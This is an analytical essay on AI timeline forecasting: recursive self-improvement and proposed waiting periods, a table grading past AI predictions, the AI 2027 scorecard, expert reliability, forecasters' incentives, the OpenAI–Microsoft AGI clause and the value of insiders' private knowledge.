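Suppose each generation of AI makes research r times as fast, but the next generation needs d times as much research. Each generation then takes d/r times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and d is 1.5, and the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7. The total time never exceeds 48 months, however many generations there are. If d is 2.5 instead, the generations take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, even though research doubles in speed each time.

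METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the detailed analysis. The evidence therefore supports further acceleration over the next year more strongly than a loop that continues until every missing ability is found.

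Amodei's essays on the pace of AI development are about this loop. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Google's Logan Kilpatrick also spoke of early signs of it that month. In the sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei distinguished the present, partial version from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that today's AI could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

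Anthropic had by then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Like OpenAI's decision to close Sora, the delay is good evidence that the company's leaders believe their own claim that AI could soon build more capable AI. They can believe this without believing that AI will solve every problem between present systems and AGI.

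Amodei also wants to slow the loop. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on its successors, except for safety research. He has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes as one of several rules for powerful new models. If each generation had to wait before helping to build the next, a 60-day rule would allow at most about six generations a year and a 90-day rule about four, even if research and training took no time.

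## How earlier confident statements turned out

Altman's deadline for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and in 2025 Amodei suggested that a "country of geniuses" might exist by 2026 or 2027. Neither deadline has fully passed. But people have made confident statements about AI since the 1950s, and the deadlines for most of those in the table have passed. The table is current as of early December 2026. It lists well-known statements rather than a random sample, and people may remember bold forecasts that failed better than dull ones that came true.

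| Who and when | Wording or number | What would count as true | Outcome | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" | Ten scientists make such an advance in one summer, for example on language or abstraction | Too early: the 1956 workshop led to no agreed breakthrough | Fairly clear, though "significant" is vague |
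| Herbert Simon, 1965 | "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can ..." | Machines can do every human job by 1985 | Too early | Clear |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Programs that can beat anyone at chess will be "programs of general intelligence" | No program that only plays chess beats the world champion | Too cautious: Deep Blue did in 1997 | Clear, though he called it speculation |
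| Forecasters on the Hypermind platform, 2021 | 12.7% on the MATH test by June 2022 | A best score near 13% | Too cautious: the best score was 50.3% | Clear |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | "it's never gonna learn about this" | No model trained on text learns that an object moves with the table it is on | Too cautious: models answered correctly within about a year | Clear |
| FRI's forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | Gold-medal score around those years | Too cautious: it happened in 2025 | Fairly clear, since a median leaves room for earlier dates |
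| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" is "probably next year, within two years" | Such a system exists by April 2026 | Too early | Clear |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 | Agents do staff work and materially change companies' output | Mixed | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, February 2025 | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" exists by the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
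| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code" | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Too early | Fairly clear |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months AI may write "essentially all of the code" | AI writes nearly all code by March 2026 | Close at Anthropic, by its staff's account; unproven elsewhere | Disputed |

In their Dartmouth proposal, John McCarthy and his three co-authors promised more than the scientists could achieve in a summer, though much less than creating AI, which people often say they expected. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong and two colleagues, examines the proposal as one of five famous predictions and concludes that experts are generally overconfident.

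In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did eventually beat the world champion, but it took forty years.

Forecasters have also been far too cautious. In a forecasting contest, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for predictions of AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025, but a Google model reached it in June 2022.

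When a sceptic names a limit and a machine passes it, the sceptic was wrong about that limit, but AGI may be no closer. Hofstadter thought that playing chess better than anyone would take general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it took much less. Some tests that AI systems have passed recently may also take much less than general intelligence.

Altman wrote "may", so strictly no outcome could have proved him wrong. If he meant that the change was likely, the evidence is mixed. By September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. But AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that agents for everyday errands struggled to gain widespread use. It also cites a randomised trial by METR in which open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025.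 Karpathy thought that programming agents basically didn't work before December.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made his forecast about code at a Council on Foreign Relations event and did not specify whose code he meant. Six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that people put into use. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from a chatbot's summary of surveys. Some developers also doubted the forecast, but one start-up founder said he wouldn't be surprised if AI was drafting 90% of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps.

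Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) used the most charitable reading of Amodei's forecast, that he meant only his own company. Seven months after the forecast, it concluded that even this was probably not true.

Amodei's longer-term forecast proved more accurate. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code and that he had not edited any by hand for more than two months (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later gave a lower figure, saying that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Daring Fireball had expected to laugh at the forecast, but a year after it was made, *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had been wrong mainly in putting it too simply.

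The share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, because agents may add code that nobody would otherwise have written. If Anthropic's contributors had still written as much code by hand as before, the eightfold rise in the code they merged would have made AI's share 87.5%. Cherny's account suggests that many of them have stopped writing code by hand, but we can't infer this from the percentage.

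### How AI 2027 did in its first year

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is easier to score fairly than a single remark because it made many numerical predictions. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 by estimating, for each one, how fast events moved compared with the scenario. For example, if the scenario expected a company to reach a certain revenue in six months and the company took twelve, the pace would be 0.5.

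Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, which the group summarised as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, which it considers less informative than predictions about what AI systems can do. That is a sensible reason, but the choice of average changes the result a good deal.

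The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

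The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that agents would be useful but unreliable. It conceded that some of these were easy because they were already true when it published them. It had also imagined one American company three to nine months ahead of the others, but later estimated the real lead at two months or less. The group assessed its own predictions, although it released a spreadsheet of the numerical ones and their results.

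The grade gives a new date by simple division. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

or December 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

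In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase comes from a change in measures, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. At 80%, the period would start in June 2027 instead of December. By November the group considered a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. Its first grading of the scenario described 2025 reasonably well, but the pace that year was a poor guide to the pace in 2026.

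Respondents to AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic about a test score and too pessimistic about revenue. Epoch AI describes the survey as a way to track a worldview like that of AI 2027. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, according to AI Futures Project.

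### What expertise has been worth

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

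Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion rested on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala's public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning intuition without further reasons. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

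Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. AGI researchers predicted much as futurists did, and both groups were more optimistic than other AI researchers, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

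A popular explanation for forecasts that put AGI about 20 years away is that they make a researcher's work seem relevant but are distant enough that nobody can prove the researcher wrong soon. That explanation fits badly with today's forecasts of one to three years, which soon put the forecaster's reputation at risk. Forecasts of about 20 years can also turn out to be right. Legg's 2011 forecast for 2028, 17 years ahead, looks more reasonable now than it did then.

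Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. But a prediction made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short timelines. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the others would fail too.

The more useful part of their study covers when expert judgement should be reliable. Psychologists have found that experts do best when they get quick feedback, repeat similar tasks and can break a problem into parts. Someone predicting the first AGI gets no feedback until it arrives or the date passes. Forecasters now get feedback on smaller things, such as benchmark scores and revenue, far more often than in 2012. This feedback should improve their short-range forecasts, but it doesn't test whether they are right about what AGI still needs.

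Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes hard work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind, but the date of an insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and they took the problem's age as a hint that a solution was probably not close. A proof that is very likely correct came 14 years later, so an insight can arrive surprisingly early as well as late.

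A prediction of when AGI will arrive, if based on scaling, is sound only if developers already know how to build it. Armstrong and Sotala thought that people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power needed to show that no new insight was required, but often didn't. Amodei does try to show this with his seven ingredients, and researchers can examine his argument, though many don't accept it.

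A careful 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra also turned out to be wrong. It estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation for AI that transforms the economy. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, and later estimates put the figure nearer 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold improvement. This assumption, the one she had said she was least sure of, made her model much too cautious.

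AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, finds that people who choose to predict AI publicly also tend to expect it sooner than similar people who answer surveys. A reader who follows only interviews and conference speeches will therefore think researchers expect AGI sooner than they actually do.

### Who gains from a forecast

Executives have reason to predict that AGI is near, because the prospect attracts investors and staff. Musk's AI company, xAI, announced $6 billion in new funding the month after his 2024 forecast. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) connects this plan with OpenAI's latest agreement with Microsoft.

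Critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta and started a company to build world models, and Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab depends on people believing that LLMs can't learn continually. Sutskever's company is more attractive to investors if scaling isn't enough. ARC Prize gets more attention when its tests expose weaknesses in the leading models. Marcus has spent years building a reputation as a critic of LLMs. Groups that warn about AI, including the AI Futures Project, attract more readers and donors when people think danger is close.

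As with Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, none of this makes anyone's claim false. An interest matters because it gives a person a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, which makes their saying it less informative. Suppose you give AGI within five years a 30% chance. A disinterested expert would say that it was near 90% of the time if that were true, and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing the expert say so, you should raise your estimate to

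(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

If you start with a 30% estimate that a claim about AGI is true, hearing it from an executive who is raising money should change that estimate very little. The executive might make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, which would raise your estimate only to about 33%. If the executive is equally likely to make it whether or not it is true, your estimate stays at 30%. Neither case lowers your estimate, so "he would say that" is no reason to believe the opposite.

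A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. Chollet praised o3's ability to adapt two months after writing that deep learning alone would not beat his test, and Altman told OpenAI's admirers in January 2025 to lower their expectations. Neither man had much to gain from these statements. Data that outsiders can check are better still, because they don't depend on anyone's motives.

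### The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement

For several years OpenAI could have gained directly from declaring that it had achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement through the companies' announcements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars.

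A 2023 agreement added a financial test. According to documents that journalists described in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test would have made it hard to declare AGI early, but profit depends on prices and competition as well as on what a system can do.

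OpenAI could still decide by itself when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare it too early (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI, because it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel agreed. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

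In April 2026 the companies removed the remaining incentive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause by name, but Willison concluded that the clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Exame adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

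So when Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, OpenAI had nothing to gain from it under the contract, though a wish to sell Astra might explain the statement. The change also removed the October 2025 requirement that independent experts verify a formal declaration before it affected Microsoft. OpenAI's leaders can now say that AGI has arrived without anyone having to examine the claim.

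### Private knowledge

The executives see unreleased models, and their defenders are sometimes right that this should make their confidence count for more than an outsider's doubt. In November 2024, after several news reports that progress from scaling was slowing, Altman posted "there is no wall". Five weeks later OpenAI announced o3, whose score on the first ARC-AGI test surprised even Chollet. METR's recent study of Anthropic also supports the defenders' argument, because the company's acceleration was clear only when METR included models the public could not use.

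At other times private knowledge has not helped. Musk had full access to Tesla's driving software when he said in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's first small robotaxi service opened in 2025, with employees on board to monitor safety. OpenAI staff also had inside knowledge when their posts fed rumours in January 2025 that the company had built AGI, but 15 months later Brockman put OpenAI only 70 to 80% of the way there.

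Amodei's forecast about code falls between these cases. He was right about the direction but several months too early even for Anthropic, where he could see how fast programmers were adopting the company's tools. He also spoke as though other companies would change as quickly as his own. People inside a leading AI company may know much more about what its models can do than about how fast everyone else will use them.

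One of the best long-range forecasts was "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Four years later it read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, so he did not base it on unreleased models he saw as an employee there.

Altman was right about a model that already existed and that the public would see within weeks, while Musk was wrong about work that Tesla had not finished. An executive with access to an unreleased model can know what the public will see in a few months, but not how long an unsolved problem will take. Private knowledge should therefore count for more in a forecast about next spring than in one about 2029. It may also count for more now than it did in 2024, because companies have begun to hold back some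 of their strongest models, such as the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.
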